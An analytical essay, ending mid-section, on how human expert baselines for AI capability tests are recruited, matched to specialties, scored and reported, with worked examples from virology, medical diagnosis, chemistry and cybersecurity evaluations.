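The main review of human baselines is *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference. It draws on research on measurement and AI testing to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues turned these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published human baselines. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough to measure reliably how models and people differ, even though developers often claim "super-human" results.

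McCaslin and colleagues relied heavily on this review and list some of the faults it covers. Samples are often too small, which makes the baseline noisy. Recruitment can favour certain kinds of people. Test makers sometimes shorten or change a test for human participants to save money, then compare the result with a model's score on the original. Some reports put a model "above human average" without specifying which humans. The 115 baselines cover AI testing in general, so the review doesn't establish how common each fault is among hazardous-knowledge tests.

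The ABC-Bench biology panels show the first fault, with only 9, 12 and 13 people. Wei and colleagues recommend doing a power calculation in advance to estimate how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The standard error gives a simpler estimate. On the DNA-design task, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 42 points, so cutting the standard error from 12 points to 5 would take about 70 baseliners. At $200 each, they would cost $14,000 for that task alone.

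McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers effort as well as qualifications. At a minimum, a developer has to report how much time the baseliners had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it also has to explain how it motivated them, report how long they actually spent on a typical question, and disclose any signs that they weren't trying. Effort matters because a panel that doesn't try hard sets a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

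The guidance from 2026 covers this in less detail. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends "statistically robust" human baselines for deciding whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. It was written for outside testers on behalf of ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The document has a section on getting the best performance out of a model but none on getting it out of a person. It also leaves out expert capability assessment, which tests whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level.

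Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested, more practically, that researchers agree on common conventions for baselines and control groups. Makers of biology tests could start with the rule for who qualifies as an expert. Readers could then at least compare the virologists' 22.1% with the Institute's 38% without first working out who the two sets of experts were.

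## How well specialists answer questions inside and outside their own specialty

A virologist can meet every entry requirement for a panel and still not be an expert on a particular question. Virologists grow viruses, measure how much virus a sample contains, alter viral genes and study infected cells under the microscope, but few do all of this regularly. Test makers therefore match questions to each expert's subspecialty. SecureBio did this for the Virology Capabilities Test, and its virologists still averaged only 22.1%.

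The virologists' low score is harder to explain because SecureBio matched the questions to areas they had claimed. If it had assigned questions at random, most readers would attribute the low score to questions from other people's fields. The matching makes a model that beats the virologists look more impressive, but it also makes the test look worse.

### How SecureBio matched questions to virologists

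Published accounts differ on how many virologists contributed to the test's 322 questions. SecureBio counted 68 experts who had submitted questions by the end of the writing phase, whereas AI Frontiers credited 57 virologists with co-developing the test. The simplest explanation is that 11 contributors had all their questions removed in review. Neither figure is the number of experts who took the test to set the human baseline, although a reader could easily mistake the 57 for the size of the panel that o3 beat.

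SecureBio chose each virologist's questions based on the expertise they declared, because it wanted to see how well they did on the methods they considered among their best.

Matching questions to specialties also changes how much each area counts toward the average. A model's score on the whole test weights every question equally, whereas the virologists' average gives more weight to areas that many of them claimed. Suppose experts get 40% in one area and 10% in another, and each area supplies half the questions. A panel that covers both evenly averages 25%. If three-quarters of the answers come from the harder area, the panel averages 17.5%, even though the experts' accuracy in each area is the same.

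Zhang and colleagues gave expert scores for the three SecureBio tests they used in their study of novices. Their expert score for the virology test is 0.1 points higher than the one SecureBio reported.

| Test | Experts without AI | Novices with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.2% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% |

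Novices with internet access but no AI model scored 10.4% on the human pathogen test, a third of the expert score, so on this test too the experts clearly know things that outsiders don't.

The molecular biology score suggests that narrow specialties are not the main reason experts score low. SecureBio left general molecular and cell biology out of the virology test, while the molecular biology test covers routine methods that many laboratory biologists use. If narrowness were the main reason, experts should do far better on the molecular biology test. They scored only about ten points higher than on the virology test and still missed two-thirds of the questions. Some of the ten points may be due to format, because most of the virology questions have an image and the molecular biology questions have none. Still, this was the only one of the three tests on which experts beat novices with AI,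 which is a small sign that experts do better on widely used methods.

### Why specialists might miss questions in their own field

The matching may have been too coarse. An area such as microscopy covers many techniques, each with many versions. Someone who has used one kind of microscope for ten years could fairly claim expertise in microscopy and still be unable to interpret images from another kind. An example in SecureBio's announcement gives some support to this explanation. Doctoral students took a failed experiment to several colleagues, which they would not have needed to do if one expert per technique were enough.

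Virologists may also have overstated their expertise. Someone who learned a technique as a student and last used it six years ago might still list it, and if the fee depended on the number of questions, a longer list would have brought in more money. Zhang and colleagues found that, on this kind of material, novices without AI were right only about 35% of the time when they said they were completely confident in an answer. Specialists probably judge themselves more accurately than novices do, but whether someone is an expert in an area is a vaguer question than whether an answer is right, so it leaves more room for optimism.

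Another possibility is that the questions reflect the experience of individual laboratories. AI Frontiers wrote that niche but practical problems in the contributors' own experiments inspired many of the questions, so an answer might hold for one group's equipment and habits but not for another's. The models' scores are good evidence against this as a full explanation. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% of the questions exactly right, while guessing would have produced only a few per cent. A model cannot work out one laboratory's undocumented practices, so at least about two-fifths of the answers must be within reach of someone who has read widely and reasons well. The participants also seem to have found the problems realistic. SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched them on such questions would make them more productive in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains.

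Mistakes in the answer key can explain very little of the virologists' low score. If one answer in ten in the key were wrong, correcting them all would raise the virologists' score from 22.1% to about 24.6%, assuming they did as well on the corrected questions as on the rest. For their true score to be 60%, about 63% of the answers in the key would have to be wrong. An accurate model could then score at most 37%, but o3 scored higher.

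Competent specialists may also disagree with each other, and under exact-match scoring even a little disagreement lowers their scores substantially. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges clear statements correctly 95% of the time. If 60% of the field agrees with the key on a contested statement, she has a 60% chance of agreeing with it too.

| Contested statements out of five | Chance that a competent specialist gets the question right |
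|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 19% |

Disagreement alone would bring her score down to 22% only if the field were split on two or three statements in every question, which is a lot for questions that other virologists had already reviewed and edited. One contested statement per question is much more plausible, and she would still lose more than a third of her marks.

### A model with ten niches

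A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of the matching. Suppose a field has ten niches of equal size, and a specialist answers 60% of the questions in her own niche correctly and 10% of the others. If she gets random questions, one in ten comes from her niche, and she scores

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

With perfect matching she scores 60%. Her knowledge is the same in both cases.

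Real matching probably falls between these extremes. Let *m* be the share of her questions that truly belong to her niche, *a* her score inside the niche and *b* her score outside it. Her overall score is then

*S* = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*,

which means that *m* = (*S* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). If *S* is 22.1%, *a* is 60% and *b* is 10%, then *m* is about 24%. So a strong specialist would score 22.1% if only 24% of her questions truly matched her niche, even though that is more than twice the share she would get by chance. A weak specialist who can answer only 22.1% of the questions in her own niche would get the same score with perfect matching.

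Other assumptions give other shares, but *b* should be above the roughly 5% that novices scored with only the internet, because a virologist outside her niche still knows some virology. On GPQA, after correction for guessing, outsiders scored 12% and specialists 53%, though those outsiders worked in entirely different sciences. The table shows what share of questions would have to truly match the virologists' specialties to produce their 22.1% score.

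| Score inside own niche | 5% outside it | 10% outside it | 15% outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 61% | 47% |
| 40% | 49% | 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 31% | 24% | 16% |
| 80% | 23% | 17% | 11% |

Probably either SecureBio's matching mostly failed or the virologists were not strong in their own niches. If at least half of the questions matched their specialties, the virologists scored at most about 39% on those questions. If they scored 60% or more in their niches, as one might expect of good specialists, more than two-thirds of the questions fell outside those niches.

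If strong specialists were mostly answering questions from outside their niches, the right specialist for a given question would get it right 60% of the time, compared with o3's 43.8%, and o3 would have beaten people only on subjects outside their own specialties. If the specialists were weak but well matched to their questions, o3's result is more impressive, because it also beat the right specialists.

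Several modest faults together can also produce a score close to the actual one. Suppose each question has one contested statement, so that a competent specialist gets 49% inside her niche. If half of her questions fall in that niche and she scores 10% on the rest, she averages about 30%. If one answer key in ten is also wrong, her average drops to about 27%. A short time limit or declining effort could account for the remaining difference. The final score is then less than half of what a competent specialist would get on well-matched questions.

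### Data that would separate the explanations

Total scores do little to distinguish a strong specialist given poorly matched questions from a weak one given well-matched questions. A strong specialist answering 20 questions, five of which match their specialty, would average 4.5 correct answers with a standard deviation of 1.6. A weak specialist with the same average on 20 well-matched questions would have a standard deviation of 1.9, which is too close to tell the two apart from their totals.

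Giving each baseliner some random questions as a control would help only a little in distinguishing strong specialists from weak ones. In the ten-niche model, the strong specialist scores 15% on random questions and the weak one about 11%, so a panel would need a great many answers to detect the difference reliably.

It would be much cheaper to ask each baseliner, before she answers a question, whether she has used the technique it covers in the past two years. If the panel consists of strong specialists who are poorly matched to the questions, they should answer about 24 of every 40 questions on familiar techniques correctly, and about four of every 40 on unfamiliar ones. If the panel consists of weak specialists who are well matched, they will mark most questions as familiar and answer about nine of every 40 of those correctly. Baseliners have to rate their familiarity first because people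 who have just struggled with a question tend to decide that it was outside their field.

This still leaves open whether the questions or keys are at fault. To find out, a test maker could give the same question to people at different distances from its author, who should do as follows:

| If the main problem is | A colleague from the author's laboratory | Specialists elsewhere who use the technique | Other virologists |
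|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse matching or generous self-rating | Right | Right | Mostly wrong |
| One laboratory's experience | Right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| A wrong key | May repeat the author's mistake | Wrong, but with the same answer as each other | Mostly wrong |
| Real disagreement | Unpredictable | Split between several answers | Split, with more errors |

The column for specialists in other areas is the most informative. It needs at least two of them per question, because a single wrong answer could be the fault of either the specialist or the answer key. If four people each spent half an hour on each of 100 questions, the work would take 200 hours. At the rate GPQA's makers paid, it would cost about $20,000, a little over half of the grant that Open Philanthropy recorded for studying experts on the virology test.

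Subspecialty matching makes this kind of study harder because it sends different questions to different people, so few questions get answers from several specialists in the same technique. A test maker with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting a few answers to each of the 322 questions and collecting more answers to only some of them.

### Case specificity in medicine

Medical educators have studied uneven expertise since the 1970s, because they have to decide from a few hours of examination whether someone is fit to practise. In *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) watched experienced physicians work through cases in which actors played the patients. Peers had named some of the physicians as outstanding diagnosticians, and the study was meant to show how their reasoning differed from the others'. It found little difference between the two groups, and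 also that a physician's success on one case was a poor guide to success on the next.

A physician's score on one case only weakly predicts their score on another, a pattern researchers now call case specificity. Studies have usually put the correlation between the two scores between 0.1 and 0.3, where 0 would mean that one case is useless for predicting the next and 1 would mean that one case is enough to rank all the candidates.

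Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, gives a way of working out what this means for a test. It splits the variation in scores into parts:

- Person variance is how much people differ in their average ability over all possible cases.
- Case variance is how much cases differ in difficulty for everybody.
- Person-by-case variance is how much particular people do better or worse on particular cases than their ability and the case's difficulty would predict. In most studies this part also contains plain random error.

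If everyone takes the same cases, difficulty affects everyone equally and drops out of the comparison between people. The correlation between two cases, *r*, is then the person variance divided by the sum of the person variance and the person-by-case variance. The reliability of an average over *n* cases, meaning how closely it would agree with an average over another *n* cases, is

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

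| Correlation between two cases | 10 cases | 20 cases | 36 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Examiners commonly want a reliability of at least 0.8 before they make decisions about individuals. If scores on different cases correlate at 0.2, reaching that reliability takes 16 cases. Examiners therefore moved from a few long cases to many short ones, although researchers had not agreed on the cause of case specificity.

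If troubleshooting in virology is as uneven as diagnosis, each baseliner would need to answer 16 questions, which would take four to eight hours at 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even that would be too few questions to rank baseliners under subspecialty matching, because they answer different questions, and a virologist whose area has easy ones looks like a better virologist. The panel's average is affected less, because good and bad luck with questions tend to cancel out across people.

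The cause of case specificity matters more for explaining the virologists' 22% average. The obvious candidate is knowledge, as when a physician who has treated many patients with kidney disease does well on a kidney case and badly on a skin case. If knowledge is the only cause, matching questions more closely to each expert's specialty would raise scores a lot, and the virologists' low average suggests that their questions were matched too coarsely.

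Kevin Eva, in *On the Generality of Specificity* (2003), argued that differences in knowledge do not fully explain why performance varies from case to case. Psychologists find the same inconsistency in many tasks outside medicine, and people who have the relevant knowledge often fail to use it when the context changes. Norman, Bordage and colleagues then tested the knowledge explanation in *How Specific Is Case Specificity?* (2006), using a Canadian licensing examination that asked several questions about each case. If knowledge of particular diseases were the cause, a candidate should do consistently well or consistently badly on the questions about one case. But most of the inconsistency was between questions on the same case.

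If the same pattern holds on a hazardous-knowledge test, a virologist's knowledge comes in patches smaller than any area she could name on a form. She could answer one question on her main technique and miss the next, and matching questions to her stated specialty, however closely, would not bring her to 60%. A specialist who seemed weak even on perfectly matched questions would then be a normal, competent one. The comparison is limited because licensing candidates are newly trained doctors, while virologists with six years of research have had longer to fill the gaps. Still, it suggests that the ten-niche model is too simple, because the model assumes that a specialist is equally good across her whole niche.

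Specialists' uneven knowledge also fits SecureBio's explanation of the models' lead. Specialists have different gaps, so a model trained on the work of many of them should have fewer gaps than any one specialist.

### Generalist doctors and specialist cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested medical diagnosis without matching doctors to cases by specialty. The researchers turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them because they are difficult and instructive, into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the case file supplies the results. A second model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because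 the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

The researchers recruited 21 doctors who practised in the United States or Britain. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. The researchers asked each doctor to work alone through as many of the 56 most recent cases as they could, with no limit on time or tests. They barred the doctors from using search engines, AI models or online medical sources, because the published cases can be found on the web. The doctors completed about 36 cases each and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

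The doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best got 41%. Microsoft's system, which ran on o3, got 79.9% in a low-cost setting and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. The marking doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Microsoft's own physicians re-marked 56 diagnoses from the doctors and 56 from the system, they disagreed with the automatic marker on only five.

Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the system as emulating a panel of physicians who work together on a case. The simulated panel doesn't seem to have given the system much of an unfair advantage over doctors working alone, since o3 got 78.6% without it. The panel mainly saved money on tests.

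The usual objection is that the study compared the system with internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. TechCrunch made this point, according to 박 (2026), a Korean news report titled *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Nori and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper, where they called their figure for physicians a first-order approximation and noted that generalists might refer such cases to specialists. Their wording is less careful in the introduction, where they wrote that the system surpassed "experienced physicians" by a factor of four, although the abstract compares it with "generalist physicians".

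They reply that the cases cover so much of medicine that no single doctor could be expected to master them all, so a panel of specialists would also have struggled with most of them. They leave open whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams. They also mention clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places, where a generalist is a fair comparison because a patient may have nobody else to see.

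The reply is a reasonable defence of the recruitment, but it supports a narrower claim than "four times as accurate as doctors". The researchers could have sent each case to a specialist in the right field, as SecureBio tried to do with its questions. But working out which field a case belongs to is part of the puzzle, so a blood specialist who was sent a case because it seemed to suit her would already have a large hint. Virology questions don't have this problem, since the technique is given in the question.

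Microsoft has since answered the objection about reference materials. A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores from it:

| Cases | Physicians | Microsoft's system | System's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
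| Complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| More typical emergency department cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points and reduced the system's accuracy from nearly four times theirs to a little over twice. News reports cited different comparisons. 박 led with the largest multiple, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the system as "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which also specifies the kind of doctor. The comparison did not include specialist teams, as EconoTimes noted.

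SecureBio's virologists could consult anything except AI models and colleagues, so the fairer comparison for their 22.1% is the physicians' 36%. The virologists scored lower on questions from their own areas than the generalist physicians did on questions from all specialties. Exact-match scoring probably accounts for some of this, because the medical marker accepted diagnoses with minor omissions and SecureBio's scoring accepted no omissions. Even so, a score in the twenties or thirties does not show that someone was working outside their specialty.

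The emergency cases come closer to showing the effect of specialty by itself. Physicians scored 11 points higher on them than on the complex cases with references, and 25 points higher than on the complex cases without. This is probably because the physicians were used to seeing such patients. If the emergency cases had just been easier, Microsoft's system should have done better on them too, but it did three points worse.

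## Expert comparisons in chemistry and cybersecurity

### Chemists outside their own branch

Chemists specialise much as doctors do. An organic chemist makes and alters carbon compounds. A toxicologist studies what substances do to the body and at what dose, and may have trained in biology or pharmacy. Either could sit on a panel of expert chemists. On a general test such as ChemBench, a single average would combine each person's scores in their own subject with their scores in subjects they last studied as undergraduates.

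Mixing specialties in one test matters most for toxicology and chemical safety, the part of chemistry closest to hazardous knowledge. For example, a test might have 20 questions on organic chemistry and 20 on toxicology.

| | Organic chemistry | Toxicology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemist | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Toxicologist | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Model | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The model has the highest overall score, but each specialist scores well above it in their own subject. The organic chemist's 30% in toxicology mostly reflects old lectures and laboratory safety training. It doesn't measure expertise in toxicology, since a toxicologist scores more than twice as much. It is also a poor measure of skill in organic chemistry, because a brilliant organic chemist and a mediocre one would probably score about the same.

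The toxicology baseline then depends on who is on the panel. Eight organic chemists and two toxicologists would average 39% on the toxicology questions. The model's 55% would be about 40% higher than this "expert chemist" average but 20 points below the toxicologists' score. The toxicologists' score is the right comparison because anyone with a toxicology problem would ask a toxicologist.

A chemistry degree clearly helps on GPQA's chemistry questions, where chemists outscored skilled outsiders by 41 points. The gap between experts and outsiders was 24 points in both biology and physics. But the chemistry gap doesn't measure how well one kind of chemist answers another kind's questions.

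The UK AI Security Institute drew its 48% chemistry baseline from PhD holders in "relevant" topics, so it is unclear whether each person answered only questions from their own branch. By 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the Institute's biologists, and the Institute described performance in chemistry as quickly catching up. Some of that lag may exist because the chemists' baseline was higher than the biologists'. A score 60% above the biologists' 38% is about 61%, and the same score in chemistry would be only 27% above the chemists' baseline.

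### Levels that describe the task

In cybersecurity, "expert" often describes a task, and a claim that a model has reached expert level may not be based on any person's score. The Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert, by the skill and experience a human would need to complete them. An apprentice-level task needs less than a year of experience, and an expert-level task typically needs more than ten years.

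In late 2023, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks. In 2025 the best completed half, and the Institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic's Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

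GPT-5.5's 71.4% is not directly comparable to a biology score because the implied human score is different. Virologists set a baseline of 22.1% by taking the test themselves. On a rated test, an expert can do the expert-level tasks by definition, so the implied baseline is 100% and a model at 71.4% seems to fall short. But real professionals would almost certainly fail some of these tasks. If they passed half, GPT-5.5 would be reported, in the style of the biology tests, as scoring over 40% higher than the experts. Rating the tasks may therefore make a model look weaker than measuring people would.

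A rating also hides the specialty. The Institute's 95 challenges are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and they draw on skills that professionals usually develop separately:

- Web exploitation is finding flaws in websites and web applications, such as a search box that lets a visitor read the database behind it.
- Binary exploitation is making a finished program misbehave, usually by corrupting its memory.
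- Reverse engineering is working out what a program does without seeing the code its programmers wrote.
- Cryptography, in these contests, is mostly finding mistakes in how a system uses encryption.

Someone who has tested websites for 20 years may be a beginner at cryptography. Ten years of experience should therefore mean ten years in the relevant specialty, and hardly anyone has that much experience in all four specialties.

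The ratings don't predict very well what models will find hard. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, groups the tasks in its FrontierCyber suite by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Rated difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

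The older model did about equally well on the first three difficulty levels, and the newer one did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Each level had few tasks, so this could be chance. We would also expect this pattern if raters judge difficulty by what tires or confuses people, since a model can read a lot of code without getting tired. The ratings were still informative at the highest level, where neither model solved any tasks.

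### Hours that experts estimated

The Institute also rates tasks by length, meaning the time a human expert would need to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given chance of success, often 50%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised the method for software tasks. For its cyber tasks, the Institute uses experts' estimates of how long each would take. By these estimates, the 50% horizon was under ten minutes at the start of 2023 and had passed an hour by the middle of 2025.

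In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI calls benchmarks of this kind "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

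If experts overestimate the length of every task by half, every horizon comes out 50% too long, but the doubling time stays the same. If the error grows with task length, the doubling time changes too. Suppose experts are right about one-hour tasks but estimate eight hours for tasks that really take four. If the error grows steadily between those points, the true time in hours is the estimate raised to the power of two-thirds. Each doubling of the estimated horizon is then only two-thirds of a doubling in true hours, so an eight-month doubling time becomes 12 months, and 4.7 months becomes about seven.

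Growth like this is plausible, because people have less experience with long tasks to guide their estimates. But the error could just as easily go in the other direction, since programmers are known for underestimating long jobs. The only way to find out is to time people doing the tasks.

News reports tend to drop the word "estimated". GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73. According to Digital Today, AISI said a human expert "could spend about 12 hours" on it, which would make the model nearly 70 times as fast. It is unclear from this wording whether anyone had spent 12 hours on the task.

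Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* was more careful about The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small company's network, reporting that AISI had "estimated" it would take an expert 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A professional might also fail some attempts, but the 20-hour estimate assumes success.

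### Hours that people actually spent

Capture-the-flag contests provide measured solve times because organisers record when each team submits the hidden text. Researchers often use the "first blood" time, which is how long the first team took to solve a challenge. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, relied mainly on these times to estimate task length and found much shorter horizons than METR had found for software. A reader objected that first-blood times reflect the fastest competitors rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the difference.

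The effect can be large. Suppose 100 teams solve a challenge in a typical time of three hours, and about two-thirds of them take between an hour and a half and six hours. If the times have the usual skewed spread, the fastest team takes about half an hour. A model that can solve the challenge then gets credit for a half-hour task, even though most teams needed several hours. Teams may also split the work, so the recorded time understates the total effort.

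Completion times vary widely even among people of similar skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice, who worked with an AI tool, with other people on several contest challenges. On one challenge, beginners averaged three hours, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts about 37 minutes, while the novice took seven hours. On another, intermediate players averaged 7.7 hours with a standard deviation of 9.1 hours. With a spread that large, one person's time is a poor guide to how long the task takes.

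Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, involved ten security professionals in its 2026 study of offensive tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models at the time succeeded half the time on tasks that would take experts roughly three hours. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a write-up of a newsletter on AI research, describes a new set of 291 tasks with time estimates "calibrated" by the ten professionals. This seems to mean that the estimates were more than guesses, but that the professionals didn't time every task. Even if they did, each would have had to complete about 29 tasks to cover the set once, and one time per task doesn't show how much experts vary.

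Lyptus Research's recruiting notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered professionals tasks matched to their skills, much like subspecialty matching in virology. Matching shortens the human completion times, so models get shorter time horizons than they would if tasks were assigned at random. For example, a task might take a binary-exploitation specialist three hours and a web specialist 12. If the task is matched to the binary-exploitation specialist, a model that solves it is credited with three hours.

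Other studies measure people but don't compare experts with models. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and training, compared teams that used AI with teams that didn't in one of its contests. Milburn (2026), in *AI vs. human*, reported that the AI-assisted teams produced up to 4.1 times as much, depending on their proficiency. The 4.1 figure is for the group with the largest gain, and the people in that group still did part of the work.

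RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The Institute commissioned it to study less skilled attackers. RAND's related commentary, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, explains that novices and technical users had found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them by using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A challenge that needed an expert when its designers rated it may no longer need one, even though its rating stays the same.

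### Ten professionals on a university network

The most informative comparison in cybersecurity is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the flaws found.

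The researchers recruited through word of mouth, security communities and professional organisations. Selection depended more on past work than it did under the biology panels' rules. Seven of the ten recruits had found flaws in software with thousands of users, in some cases more than a million. The other three did security work for a living, and nine of the ten listed professional certificates. Each received a flat $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

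Lin and colleagues built an agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others and assigns them tasks. They ran two versions for 16 hours and counted only the first ten. Each valid flaw earned points for technical complexity, plus one to eight points for seriousness. The best human scored 111.4. The stronger ARTEMIS version scored 95.2 and finished second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

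How many professionals the agent beat depends on the measure:

| Measure | Stronger ARTEMIS version | Professionals it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| Seriousness of its findings | 54 | 9 of 10 |
| Technical complexity | 41.2 | 8 of 10 |
| Number of valid flaws | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of its reports that were valid | 82% | 1 of 10 |
| Total score with full marks for flaws confirmed but not exploited | 112 | 8 of 10 |

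The last row shows the published findings rescored under a different rule. Lin and colleagues deducted points when a participant confirmed a flaw without using it to break in. Without that deduction, the professional who came third among the ten would have come first with 153 points, and the agent would have dropped to third overall. Either rule is defensible, since a client might want a long list of confirmed flaws, while someone studying attackers cares more about which flaws can be used to break in.

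The agent's worst result in the table is its share of valid reports. Eight professionals submitted no false reports, whereas nearly a fifth of the agent's reports were false alarms. In one case, a version of ARTEMIS mistook a web page's normal response for a successful login, when the page had sent it back to the login screen.

With only ten professionals, small details of the set-up can affect the agent's rank. The only professional who beat the agent had studied the network from outside before receiving the machine for the test, so without that head start the agent might have beaten all ten. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of the agent's software after comparing its approach with that of one of the strongest professionals. If that is the version that finished second, the agent also had an advantage, because it benefited from an expert's work on the same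 network.

GPT-5's results also varied greatly with the software it ran in. On the network, it beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS (one of them by 0.2 points), two in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none in CyAgent. But on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, it scored almost the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%). Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS mainly improves planning and adds no knowledge of cybersecurity, which would explain why its advantage doesn't show in short, self-contained challenges.

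The paper's summary also mentions the win over nine professionals alongside a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester. But the $18 version beat five professionals, and the version that beat nine cost $59 an hour, about the same as a human tester.

The agents and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system that people control through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it works with typed commands and couldn't use the page properly. Both ARTEMIS versions got into an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load, while every professional who tried gave up. The agents would have ranked higher at a university with more old servers and fewer graphical pages.

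Lin and colleagues acknowledged that real tests usually last one to two weeks, and that the IT staff knew about this one and approved actions they would normally have blocked. They also considered ten people too few for statistical tests. The agents ran on 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are far less capable than today's models, so the study is better evidence about how such comparisons work than about how agents rank now.

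### One ranking across four specialties

Lin and colleagues asked each professional to rate their own skills from 0 (no experience) to 10 (a global expert). The group averaged 7.4 for web exploitation, 4.9 for both binary exploitation and reverse engineering, and 4.2 for cryptography. They were expert in one specialty and middling in the other three, which is probably normal for penetration testers.

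The participants' self-ratings give a rough idea of what the test measured. Across the ten people, total score has a correlation of about 0.71 with self-rated web skill, 0.45 with cryptography, 0.41 with reverse engineering and 0.25 with binary exploitation. In a group this small, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations of about 0.63 or more, and only the web figure is that high. Even that figure depends heavily on the participant who finished last and rated their own web skill at 4. The link to web skill still makes sense, because most routes into a university network run through web pages and badly configured services. Beating nine professionals on this test is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a reverse engineer.

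The opposite problem arises when a test covers all four specialties equally. If the self-ratings were test scores, a model that scored 7 in every specialty would beat all ten professionals overall, since the best all-rounder among them averages 6.75. Yet seven of the ten would outscore it in web exploitation, the skill most of them are paid for. One person would also outscore it in binary exploitation, and another in reverse engineering. A headline calling the model better than all ten professionals could be accurate, even though a client with a website to protect would do better to hire any of the seven who outscored it in web exploitation.

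Like the virologist who answers questions outside her niche, a specialist who scores low outside her field is being tested on work that nobody would give her. Capture-the-flag teams also divide work by specialty, usually with a specialist for each kind of challenge. A contest ranking compares a model with these teams, so it is a harder standard than any ranking of individuals across all four specialties.

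An attacker who works alone has to be an all-rounder, and a model that is decent at everything may help such a person more than a specialist would. An all-round ranking is therefore useful for judging danger, as long as the report describes the people in the comparison as all-rounders, not as experts in each field.

### The Institute's hardest network

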